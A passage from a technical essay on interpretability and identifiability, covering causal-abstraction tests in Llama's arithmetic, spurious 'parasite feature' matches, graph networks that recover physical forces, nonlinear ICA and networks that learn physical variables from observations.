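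Llama uses circles that represent ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on sums to predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the total and T is the number of steps in one turn of the circle. The probes worked well for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 system rather than a calendar. A total of 14 is at position 4 on the circle with ten steps and at position 14 on the circle with twenty. When the researchers set the circles to a different total, the model's answers to month, weekday and hour questions changed as expected, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. They take this as a sign that changing the circles alone may not fully override the later computation.

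They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the total is odd or even, and without them the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

This is good evidence that Llama uses the total, because the researchers trained each rotation within a single task. The training never rewarded a rotation for turning "6 + 8" into a month, so the cross-task swaps tested a real prediction. However, the swaps still failed in a large share of cases. The study also covers only one model and doesn't explain how 14 becomes February.

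### When the alignment map does the work

Program B fails the interchange test if we swap its values as they stand. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, and with the right one B passes. At the point where B has computed p and q, its state is (p, q, z). We can rewrite this as

φ(p, q, z) = ((p + q)/z, p/(p + q), z)

and swap the first coordinate:

1. The base state (15, 20, 5) becomes (7, 3/7, 5).
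2. The source state (2, 2, 2) becomes (2, 1/2, 2).
3. Putting the source's first coordinate into the base gives (2, 3/7, 5).
4. Converting back gives p = 30/7, q = 40/7 and z = 5.
5. B adds 30/7 and 40/7 and returns 10.

The hypothesis predicts this output, and the same map gives the right answer for any pair of positive inputs. But B never adds x and y before multiplying. The alignment map multiplies 2 by 5 in step 4, when it converts the new coordinates back into p and q, and B then only adds two numbers. A flexible probe has the same problem.

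A linear map can't rescue B in this way. Suppose the source's sum rises from 2 to 3. The output should then rise by 5 if the base has z = 5, but by 2 if z = 2. With a linear map, a change in the source adds the same amount whatever the base is, so the map must get at least one of these cases wrong.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If we put no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that five assumptions hold:

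- The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
- The state at every layer identifies the input, so the network has not discarded any information.
- Every possible output can still be reached from some state at each layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron for each and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

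The second assumption is necessary. Suppose program A discards x and y once it has added them. Its state is then (7, 5) for both (3, 4, 5) and (2, 5, 5). In program B, replacing p with 2 would give 22 for the first input and 27 for the second. No alignment map can make A give these different outputs, because its state is the same for both inputs. So A can't pass as B, although B can pass as A.

When the network's state does identify the input, the proof builds, in effect, a huge lookup table. The alignment map recovers the input from the state, calculates the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and stores the value in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates record the input. After a swap, the value and the record come from different inputs, a combination that no normal run produces. The inverse map can therefore send this combination to any state, and the proof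 defines it to give one from which the network produces the algorithm's answer.

The theorem only proves that such a map exists, not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps for small networks and language models. In one task, which follows the distributive law as A and B do, the network has to compute (a and b) or (b and c), which is equivalent to b and (a or c). The researchers trained one set of networks to use the first form internally and another set to use the second. With linear maps, the test correctly identified which form a network had learned. That form scored essentially perfectly, and the other scored only about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear maps, both forms scored almost perfectly on both sets of networks.

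They also tested untrained networks. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar", continued to the point where Kristi gives it to someone, and the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names reappears as the giver. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they violate the fifth assumption. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

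For the puzzle about same and different pairs, the researchers also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Even the non-linear map stayed at about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. It could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to represent such a complicated function.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that such variables exist. Allowing any map, however, makes the test meaningless. They note that research on probes never settled the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are one partial solution, and other researchers have since adapted them to interchange tests.

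### Parasite features

Linear maps gave the right result for B and for the networks trained to use one form of the distributive law, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can also produce false matches. Such a match requires two directions in the network's state, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that steers the output. The alignment map joins them, so that a difference between the groups pushes the state along the steering direction, even if the network itself never connects the two.

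One example starts with an ordinary English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. It then adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. One could then propose the absurd hypothesis that the model uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

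Let g be the gender neuron's value and n the value along the model's direction for number, where negative n leads to "is" and positive n to "are". Suppose "the man" is (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), with the same n because both are singular. The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) turns "the man" into (−1, 0) and "the woman" into (1, −2). If we replace the man's first coordinate with the woman's, we get (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model continues with "are". The connection between gender and number exists only in φ, but the swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

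Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever there is a separating direction and a steering direction, and the gap between the groups is large enough compared with the spread within them. The rotations that DAS uses can produce the same illusion, but under a stricter condition. Because a rotation can't amplify a signal, there must be much more variation along the separating direction than along the steering direction.

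The researchers then looked for this false rule in real models, with no added neuron. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number, and worked better than a rotation alone. They scored the effect on a logarithmic scale, where 3.6 means that the intended word became about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best score was 2.83 for the slightly more flexible map and 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well, with 2.53 against 2.46. A competent model of English has no reason to contain this rule, so the rotation's success is presumably spurious too.

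This false rule is unlikely to fool anyone, because an undisturbed model follows "the woman" with "is", which contradicts the hypothesis before any swap. A false match is more dangerous when the hypothesis gives the right answers, so the more worrying example is two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Feucht and colleagues studied.

At school, people add the ones, carry a 1 if needed, and then add the tens. One hypothesis in a public benchmark for interpretability methods was that Llama does something similar. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map found one at layer 20, and swapping its value changed the answers as predicted. Without further checks, this would have looked like the discovery of a carry variable that rotations had missed.

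Checks suggest that the model did not use the value the map had found. Sutter and colleagues moved the state to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answers changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

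They also removed the plane from the model's state. Accuracy on addition fell only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Feucht and colleagues saw a very different result when they zeroed their 28 neurons. Removing the plane isn't a decisive check, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In the last and perhaps most telling check, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, 3 or any other number up to 9, instead of by 10. Each of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition would use the carry to change the answer by 3, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama might still store one in some non-linear form, but if it reads the total from several circles at once,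 it may have little need for one.

### Illusions and generalisation

The dispute over such false matches predates the term "parasite feature". In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described what they called interpretability illusions. In their cases, a swap works by combining two directions. The first separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it stays constant on normal inputs but can steer the output. Makelov and colleagues considered such a match unfaithful because it relies on the model's null space, the directions that later layers ignore.

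Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not a fault in itself, and a simple case supports them. Suppose program A keeps two copies of s and later reads only the first. The copies are (7, 7) on the base input and (2, 2) on the source. The natural direction for s changes both copies together, and swapping along it gives the correct output, 10. Half of the change is in a copy that the program never reads, but it is not misleading to say that this direction represents s. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that the verdict depends on the definition of causality.

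This reply doesn't work for the gender neuron, because the map there joins two unrelated things. The map would be just as wrong if some other part of the model did use the neuron. Sutter and colleagues therefore base their criticism on the lack of a causal relation and treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. This makes the criticism stronger but harder to apply, because, as they admit, it is difficult to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

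Another reply is that a correct account of a network should predict what happens in new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which computation a system performs is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. The proof about non-linear maps does not guarantee that a map will work in new cases. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map still matched the algorithm perfectly to the trained 410-million-parameter network, but no longer matched it to the random one. The earlier success on the random network apparently depended on familiar names.

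However, testing on new inputs of the same kind doesn't expose every false match. The map that lets B pass as A is a short formula that works for all positive inputs, so further tests on such inputs would never reveal the problem. The non-linear maps for the distributive law also passed on new examples. Parasite features can generalise too. In one test, Llama had to judge whether a sentence about a film or a meal was positive, and a map made the topic control the answer. The map still scored 3.6 on nouns and adjectives it had not been trained on.

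A more demanding test is to predict something that the alignment map was not trained to produce. The swaps from sums to months do this, as does using probes trained on sums to change answers about weekdays. A parasite could pass such a test, but only if the same accidental connection worked in several tasks.

### Finding the variable and the inputs on which it works

Some newer methods give the alignment map less freedom. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) choose a set of candidate sites, such as whole layers, single neurons or the main directions in which a layer's state varies. They swap each site and compare the change in output with the change expected if the site held the variable. For our base and source, swapping the sum should change the output by 10 − 35 = −25. Swapping p in program B changes it by −13 and swapping q by −18, so neither is a good match. Over many pairs, these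 changes form a signature for each variable and each site. An algorithm called optimal transport then matches the two sets of signatures with the smallest total mismatch.

The method can produce swaps directly, without training a rotation, or select where DAS searches. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the direct swaps came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a full DAS search. Guided DAS came close to the full search's accuracy in about a twentieth of the time. Fixing the sites in advance reduces the risk that the map itself creates the connection. But the evidence is still interchange accuracy, and Chang and colleagues caution that a high score on the tested pairs doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

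A middling score is also hard to interpret. An accuracy of 78% might mean that a variable is slightly wrong for every input, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions. They then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

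In Program B, replacing both p and q with their values from the source gives the right answer whenever the base and the source have the same z, and generally fails otherwise. The inputs would therefore fall into one group for each value of z. From this pattern, we would infer that p and q jointly hold the sum multiplied by z, not the sum itself.

Li and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2-small after training it to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a true-or-false comparison. At one site, swaps intended to transfer the final answer worked about 78% of the time. The largest group of inputs consisted mostly of those for which "o₁ and o₂" was false. The final answer for those inputs equals o₃, so the site probably held o₃. They repeated the procedure and found a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂". They concluded that the model uses this form rather than the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and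 (o₂ or o₃).

The method also works on less artificial tasks. Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten short statements about people filling containers with drinks, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had links. The well-matched group contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis seems accurate near the ends of the list and poor in the middle.

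A high score within a group can be weak evidence that the model uses the value. In a test of whether Llama stores a city's language separately from its other properties, swaps succeeded 14.3% of the time overall but about 98% within groups dominated by English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping "English" for "English" should leave the answer unchanged, so a site unrelated to language would also pass.

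## How exactly can an internal value match a physical quantity?

A model can use a value that clearly corresponds to a physical quantity but differs numerically from a gauge reading. A version of program A might store 14 when the channel carries 7 litres a minute, then halve the product at the end, leaving its outputs unchanged. Training rewards only outputs, so it doesn't favour 7 over 14 or any other value that a later step can convert back. Statisticians call a variable identifiable if the data and the model's constraints leave only one possibility for it, and identifiable up to scale if the remaining possibilities differ only by a constant factor. They use similar terms for looser kinds of match.

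Forces are a good example because they have a direction as well as a size. Suppose a force pushes 3 units east and 4 units north, which we can write as (3, 4). A model might hold it as two numbers m₁ and m₂, where

m₁ = 0.6 · east − 0.8 · north
m₂ = 0.8 · east + 0.6 · north

This rotation turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8) and a second force, (5, 0), into (3, 4), so anyone who read m₁ as "east" and m₂ as "north" would mistake the second force for the first. But the rotation loses no information. Both forces still have length 5, and the two rotated forces add up to (1.6, 8.8), which rotates back to the correct total of (8, 4).

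Other maps preserve less. The table shows what a model might hold for the force (3, 4) under each kind of match, assuming the functions are continuous.

| Kind of match | Held for (3, 4) | What the match preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (3, 4) | Everything, including the units |
| Up to scale | (30, 40) | Directions and relative sizes |
| Up to rotation | (−1.4, 4.8) | Lengths, angles between forces, sums |
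| Up to an invertible linear map | (7, 4) | Sums, but not lengths or angles |
| Up to an invertible function of each component | (27, 64) | The order of the values in each component, or its reverse |
| Up to any invertible function | (67, 4) | Which forces are the same and which differ |

The fourth row adds north to east, the fifth cubes each component, and the last adds the cube of north to east. The ranking isn't perfectly strict, because cubing keeps east and north separate while a rotation mixes them.

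### Forces in a graph network

The design of some networks limits how loosely an internal value can match a physical quantity. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of particles that attract or repel each other. These networks have two learned parts, an edge model and a node model. The edge model takes the properties of two particles, a receiver and a sender, and computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages for each receiver, and the node model computes the receiver's acceleration from this total and the receiver's own properties.

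Newtonian mechanics has the same layout, since the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. But nobody tells the network that its messages should be forces. Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument that they nearly have to be. Ignore mass, so that the output is the total force, and write N for what the node model does for a given receiver. If the predictions are perfect for any number of particles, then:

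1. With one sender, N(m₁) = f₁, where m₁ is now the whole message and f₁ the force.
2. With two senders, N(m₁ + m₂) = f₁ + f₂.
3. Therefore N(m₁ + m₂) = N(m₁) + N(m₂).
4. A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that N multiplies the message by a matrix.
5. If messages have as many components as forces, and N can produce forces in every direction, then the matrix has an inverse. Each message is therefore a linear transformation of the force.

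The rotated forces above pass step 3, but the cubed ones fail. Cubing (3, 4) and (5, 0) gives (27, 64) and (125, 0), which add up to (152, 64). Taking cube roots gives about (5.3, 4), but the true total is (8, 4), so a network that adds its messages can't use cubed forces.

The argument depends on messages being short. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network with long messages could "cheat" by packing each sender's properties into the message and leaving the node model to work out the forces. Such a network might work for the number of particles used in training but fail when another is added. In tests on three-dimensional gravity, the errors of networks with more than three message components grew sharply as the number of particles rose, while networks with two or three components did much better.

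### What the messages contained

In the 2020 study, Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. The first had 100 message components and no restriction, and the second had only as many components as the simulation had dimensions, two or three. The other two started with 100 components and had a penalty that discouraged the network from using all of them. One used a sparsity penalty on the absolute size of every message component, which pushes useless ones to zero. The other used a noise penalty, which turns each component into a random draw and penalizes every departure from pure noise.

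The researchers then took the two or three components that varied most and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force's components. These are the R² values:

| Force | Dimensions | 100 components | 2 or 3 components | Sparsity penalty | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charges | 2 | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Electric charges | 3 | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| Attraction as 1/r | 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
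| Attraction as 1/r | 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| Attraction as 1/r² | 2 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Attraction as 1/r² | 3 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs | 2 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs | 3 | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

When the messages are short, they match the forces almost perfectly, as expected from the argument. When they have 100 unrestricted components, there is practically no match, yet the networks predict about as well. For springs in two dimensions, test error was 0.047 with unrestricted messages and 0.046 with short ones. So the messages represent the forces because of the restriction, and we can't tell from test error whether they do.

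The long messages may still contain information about the force despite their near-zero scores. Lees and colleagues' probes predicted soil moisture from the memory cells, but this fit predicts the message from the force, so it fails whenever the chosen components also contain something else. An unrestricted network still needs information about the force, and a probe that used all 100 components might well find it.

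The sparsity penalty works for springs and for both kinds of attraction, with scores from 0.977 to 1.000, but fails completely for electric charges. Cranmer and colleagues don't discuss this exception, and they describe the sparsity-penalised networks as having the highest correlations with the true forces. Poor prediction can't explain the failure, because in three dimensions the penalised network had a slightly lower test error on charges than the short-message network (0.94 against 0.99). Its R² was 0.002, while the short-message network's was 0.980.

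One possible cause follows from the argument about linear maps. N must be linear for a given receiver, but it may be a different matrix for each receiver, because the node model also has the receiver's mass and charge. A network could therefore leave the receiver's charge out of the message and have the node model multiply by it afterwards. The message would then be the electric field, which is the force per unit of charge. Every charge in these simulations is +1 or −1. If the field is (3, 4), the force is (3, 4) on a positive particle and (−3, −4) on a negative one, but the message is (3, 4) in both cases. With equal numbers of positive and negative receivers, a linear fit between the message and the force would give an R² of about zero, even though the message is a physical quantity.

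The published results don't establish whether this happened. The penalised network may instead have spread the force over more components than the fit examined. The short-message networks could also have left out the receiver's charge, but their high scores show that they included it.

### From messages to formulas

The linear fit requires knowing the true force. Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to look for a force law without that knowledge. They recorded 5,000 examples of the most variable message component, along with the masses, charges and relative positions that produced it. A genetic algorithm then combined variables, constants and operations such as + and ÷ at random, kept the formulas that fitted best and varied them further. It produced a list of the best formula at each level of complexity.

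For the two-dimensional 1/r law, the list included these (m₂ is the sender's mass, and Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis):

| Complexity | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15.6 m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

The selection rule is to choose the formula at which the logarithm of the error falls most for each added unit of complexity. Here that is the third formula, which has the right form because an attraction of strength m₂/r has components proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r². The weights 4.59 and −15.5 are part of the arbitrary linear map, so they carry no information about the law. With this method, the researchers recovered the force law from all eight short-message networks, six of the eight with the sparsity penalty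 (all but the two with charges) and none of the unrestricted ones.

The network matters because it divides the problem. If there are a billion candidate formulas for the message and a billion for the node model, a direct search has to consider a billion billion combinations. With a trained network, the search can fit each part separately. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the same search directly on a six-particle simulation, it produced meaningless formulas. (They also used the method on simulated dark matter, where it produced a formula that nobody had known.)

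The formula in the table doesn't contain the receiver's mass, although gravity-like forces depend on both masses. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) explains why. If the force is 6 and the receiver's mass is 2, the edge model can send 6 and the node model can divide by 2, or the edge model can send the acceleration, 3, and the node model can pass it on. Both give the same output, so training doesn't determine whether the message is a force or an acceleration. The masses in the simulations vary widely and these messages still scored 1.000, so the "true force" in the R² table is presumably the force divided by the receiver's mass, at least for the 1/r law.

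There is a similar freedom when a network learns energies instead of forces. Cranmer and colleagues built a version in which each pair of particles contributes one number to a total energy, and the network computes the motion from how this total changes with position and momentum. Any term that depends only on the charges or masses drops out of that calculation. For charged particles, the search found the expected q₁q₂/r, where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, plus small extra terms containing only constants and charges. These extra terms have no physical meaning, and no amount of training data on motion could remove them.

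The SymTorch software package can apply this kind of symbolic regression to any part of a neural network. Tan and colleagues also replaced the fixed message length with pruning. The network starts with many message components, and during training the method repeatedly measures how much each one varies over 10,240 examples and switches off those that vary least. They present this as a way to avoid needing to know the number of dimensions in advance. However, they describe pruning until the message matches the system's dimensions, and they don't explain how to recognise that point in an unfamiliar system.

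The tests covered four force laws in two dimensions, with two message components each. Pruning and short messages each gave the correct form for all eight components, though some formulas had small stray constants or lacked one of the two directions. The network with the sparsity penalty missed one component for charges and one for the 1/r² law, even though it had the lowest prediction error of the five versions on both laws.

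A match up to a linear map can make a simple law hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues took the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic system with three variables, and hid it in ten observed quantities by mixing the variables at random. Their model learned to compress the ten quantities to three and to predict how the three change. The first Lorenz equation is just 10(y − x), with x and y for the first two variables. The first equation that SymTorch extracted was

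(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

Part of the difference comes from the network's own errors, and most systems would also look more complicated in mixed coordinates. After a linear transformation back to the original variables, the extracted equations traced out the two-lobed Lorenz shape. They also predicted new trajectories better than the neural network they came from.

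### Why more data doesn't fix the variables

Unlike many models, the graph network has a target to predict and a design that assumes influences add up, as these forces do. Researchers often have only observations and want to find the quantities that produced them. The best-studied version of this problem is independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that the data came from several statistically independent sources combined by an unknown mixing function.

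If the mixing is linear, the sources can be identified up to their order and scale, as long as no more than one of them has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) credits this result to a 1994 proof by Comon and describes it as an advance over factor analysis, an older method that could not determine the rotation.

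With non-linear mixing, the problem has no unique solution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many sets of independent components exist, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) describes these sets as having "no trivial relation with each other".

If two independent sources have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, many pairs of their values plotted as points form a round cloud that looks the same in every direction. Suppose each point is then rotated around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The point (3, 4) might make a quarter turn and land on (−4, 3), while a point near the centre hardly moves. The cloud looks the same as before, so the new coordinates are also independent and bell-shaped, but each is now a complicated mixture of both sources. A model can use these rotated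 coordinates, undo the rotation in its next layer and fit the data just as well. The same method works for other continuous distributions, because one can first stretch each source separately into a bell shape.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for "disentangled" representations, in which each internal variable is supposed to stand for one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. They showed that learning these without supervision is impossible unless both the model and the data have some helpful built-in structure. In their experiments, the methods produced the intended statistical properties, but nobody could identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled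 Representations* (2020), adds that different scores for disentanglement don't always agree.

We can restore uniqueness if we know more about the sources or the mixing. For example, we might observe an extra variable, such as the season, a class label or an experimental condition. Suppose the first source varies a lot in winter and little in summer, and the second does the opposite. The cloud is then long in one direction in winter and in the other direction in summer. The model has to use the same mixing function in both seasons, and a swirl that keeps the coordinates independent in one season will generally not do so in the other. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), if the extra variable changes the distributions in sufficiently diverse ways, the sources are identifiable up to their order and an invertible function of each.

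Time can play the same role. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) credits Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) with the first fully rigorous proof for a non-linear model. They divided a time series into segments with different statistics. Later methods used each source's dependence on its own past. This is encouraging for models of rivers or weather, whose data change with the season and depend strongly on past values. But the proofs also require independent sources, and snow and soil moisture are hardly independent because they respond to the same weather.

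Another approach is to restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles on small scales. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives other conditions on the mixing alone that determine the sources up to their order and an invertible function of each. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that each source influences the mixing independently of the others, and find that this avoids several of the known false solutions.

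All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the real process. The model's fit can't confirm those assumptions, because the swirled model fits as well as the correct one.

### Variables learned from observations

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) describes SciNet, a network that shows how the kind of match depends on the assumption chosen. Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder has to answer a question from those numbers alone. For a damped pendulum, the observations were 50 positions over time, and the question was where the pendulum would be at some other moment. SciNet stored the frequency in one of its three latent variables and the damping in another, and left the third unused.

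Iten and colleagues encouraged this separation by training the latent variables to be statistically independent and by choosing frequency and damping independently in the simulations. The swirl shows that independence alone can't guarantee separation, so the network's form and training must also have helped. The researchers acknowledge that separating parameters that are correlated in the data would need further criteria.

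In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. This time the researchers required each latent variable to change by a fixed amount every week. The directions seen from Earth don't change this steadily, since Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. On the simulation's circular orbits, however, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun increase by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. SciNet never received these angles, but each of its latent variables was a linear combination of the two. It had no reason to store them separately, because any linear combination of them also changes by a fixed amount every week. Their sum, for example, increases by about 10.6 degrees.

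Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, assumed less and got a looser match. They trained a network to predict the next frames in videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames, then estimated how many independent variables were needed to describe its internal values. The estimate uses the fact that the number of points within a short distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a surface and r⁴ in a four-dimensional space. A second network then compressed the internal values to that number of variables, which the researchers call neural state variables.

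The method found the correct number of variables for systems where that number is known, such as four for a rigid double pendulum (two angles and two speeds) and six for an elastic one. The researchers made this easier by rounding to the nearest even number, since positions and velocities come in pairs. A correct count reveals little about what each variable means, because any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the number of dimensions the same.

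Chen and colleagues note that the set of variables isn't unique, since one could describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its angle and speed. The energies, however, don't distinguish a swing to the left from one to the right. To relate their variables to the usual ones, they trained a five-layer network on labels for 30% of the data. For a single pendulum, it recovered the angle with an error of about 6 degrees and the speed with an error of about 43 degrees per second, which shows that the variables approximately contain both quantities. But a network this flexible can learn a complicated conversion between the two sets of variables, so the result is far weaker than a linear match.

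### Finding out what a variable means

Even if an internal value matches a quantity only up to an invertible function, researchers can sometimes find a formula for the quantity. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, use gradients, which show the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. Suppose the quantity is g = x² + v², which is proportional to the energy of a mass on a spring with position x and speed v in suitable units, but the neuron computes g³. At x = 1 and v = 2, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of g³ is (150, 300). These differ in length but point in the same direction. The same holds at every point and for any smooth increasing function of g. Patel and Wetzel therefore search for a formula whose gradients point in the same directions as the neuron's, without needing to know which function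 the network applied.

Patel and Wetzel tested this on networks that learned to judge, for example, whether two measurements came from the same trajectory. A good way to judge this is to compute a quantity that stays constant along a trajectory, such as energy. The search found the right expression in all 12 experiments, even when the neuron's values were a strongly non-linear function of it. These expressions included energies, angular momentum and the determinant of a matrix. However, they chose the formula closest to the known answer from each list of candidates. They note that this was often the formula at which the error fell most steeply, which would be the only guide in a search for something unknown.

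Patel and Wetzel also suggest that the literature may make it look more common than it is for networks to store quantities linearly. The usual methods fail on non-linear encodings, so researchers may tend to publish the linear cases.

Another approach is to limit the freedom during training by tying each latent variable to something observed. Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, do this with a method called Edwin, which describes how a distribution changes over time. In the simplest case, the distribution at position x and time t is proportional to

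exp(−Z(t) · Y(x))

Edwin learns Z and Y, along with short formulas for how Z changes and how Y depends on x. For diffusing particles, the learned formulas have Z changing at a rate proportional to −Z² and Y proportional to x². The second formula makes the distribution a bell curve, so Z must be inversely proportional to its variance. An ordinary autoencoder, which learns to compress data and reconstruct it, might equally well store W = Z², whose rate of change is proportional to −W^(3/2), and a reader couldn't tell from that equation what W is.

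Edwin doesn't fully determine its latent variables either. Doubling Z and halving Y changes nothing, and with several latent variables, one can mix the Z's linearly and mix the Y's to compensate. In practice, the preference for short formulas limits this freedom. In ten runs from random starting points, Edwin found highly consistent equations, whereas an autoencoder that also learned equations for its latent variables gave qualitatively different ones from run to run.

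When a linear map remains undetermined, one can also compare only the properties that such a map can't change. Chung and colleagues simulated groups of neurons driven by two hidden variables with linear dynamics. Linear mixing changes the variables and the coefficients in their equations, but not the eigenvalues, which determine how fast the system oscillates and decays. For the first group, the true eigenvalues were ±0.9487i, which means oscillation without decay, and Edwin's were ±0.9488i.

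## Does accurate prediction bring the process's own variables with it?

Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy accurately predicted directions in the sky but got distances wrong, implying that the Moon was sometimes twice as far from Earth as at other times, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. The design of the graph networks that recovered forces left them little alternative, but a general-purpose network has no such restriction. Does it still compute forces, or the state of a game, because these help it to predict?

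### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

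They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at weekly or half-yearly intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. At each step, it can look up anything earlier in the sequence.)

The predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations, and repeating the last position would give about 0.998. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, so it had clearly learned a lot about how planets move.

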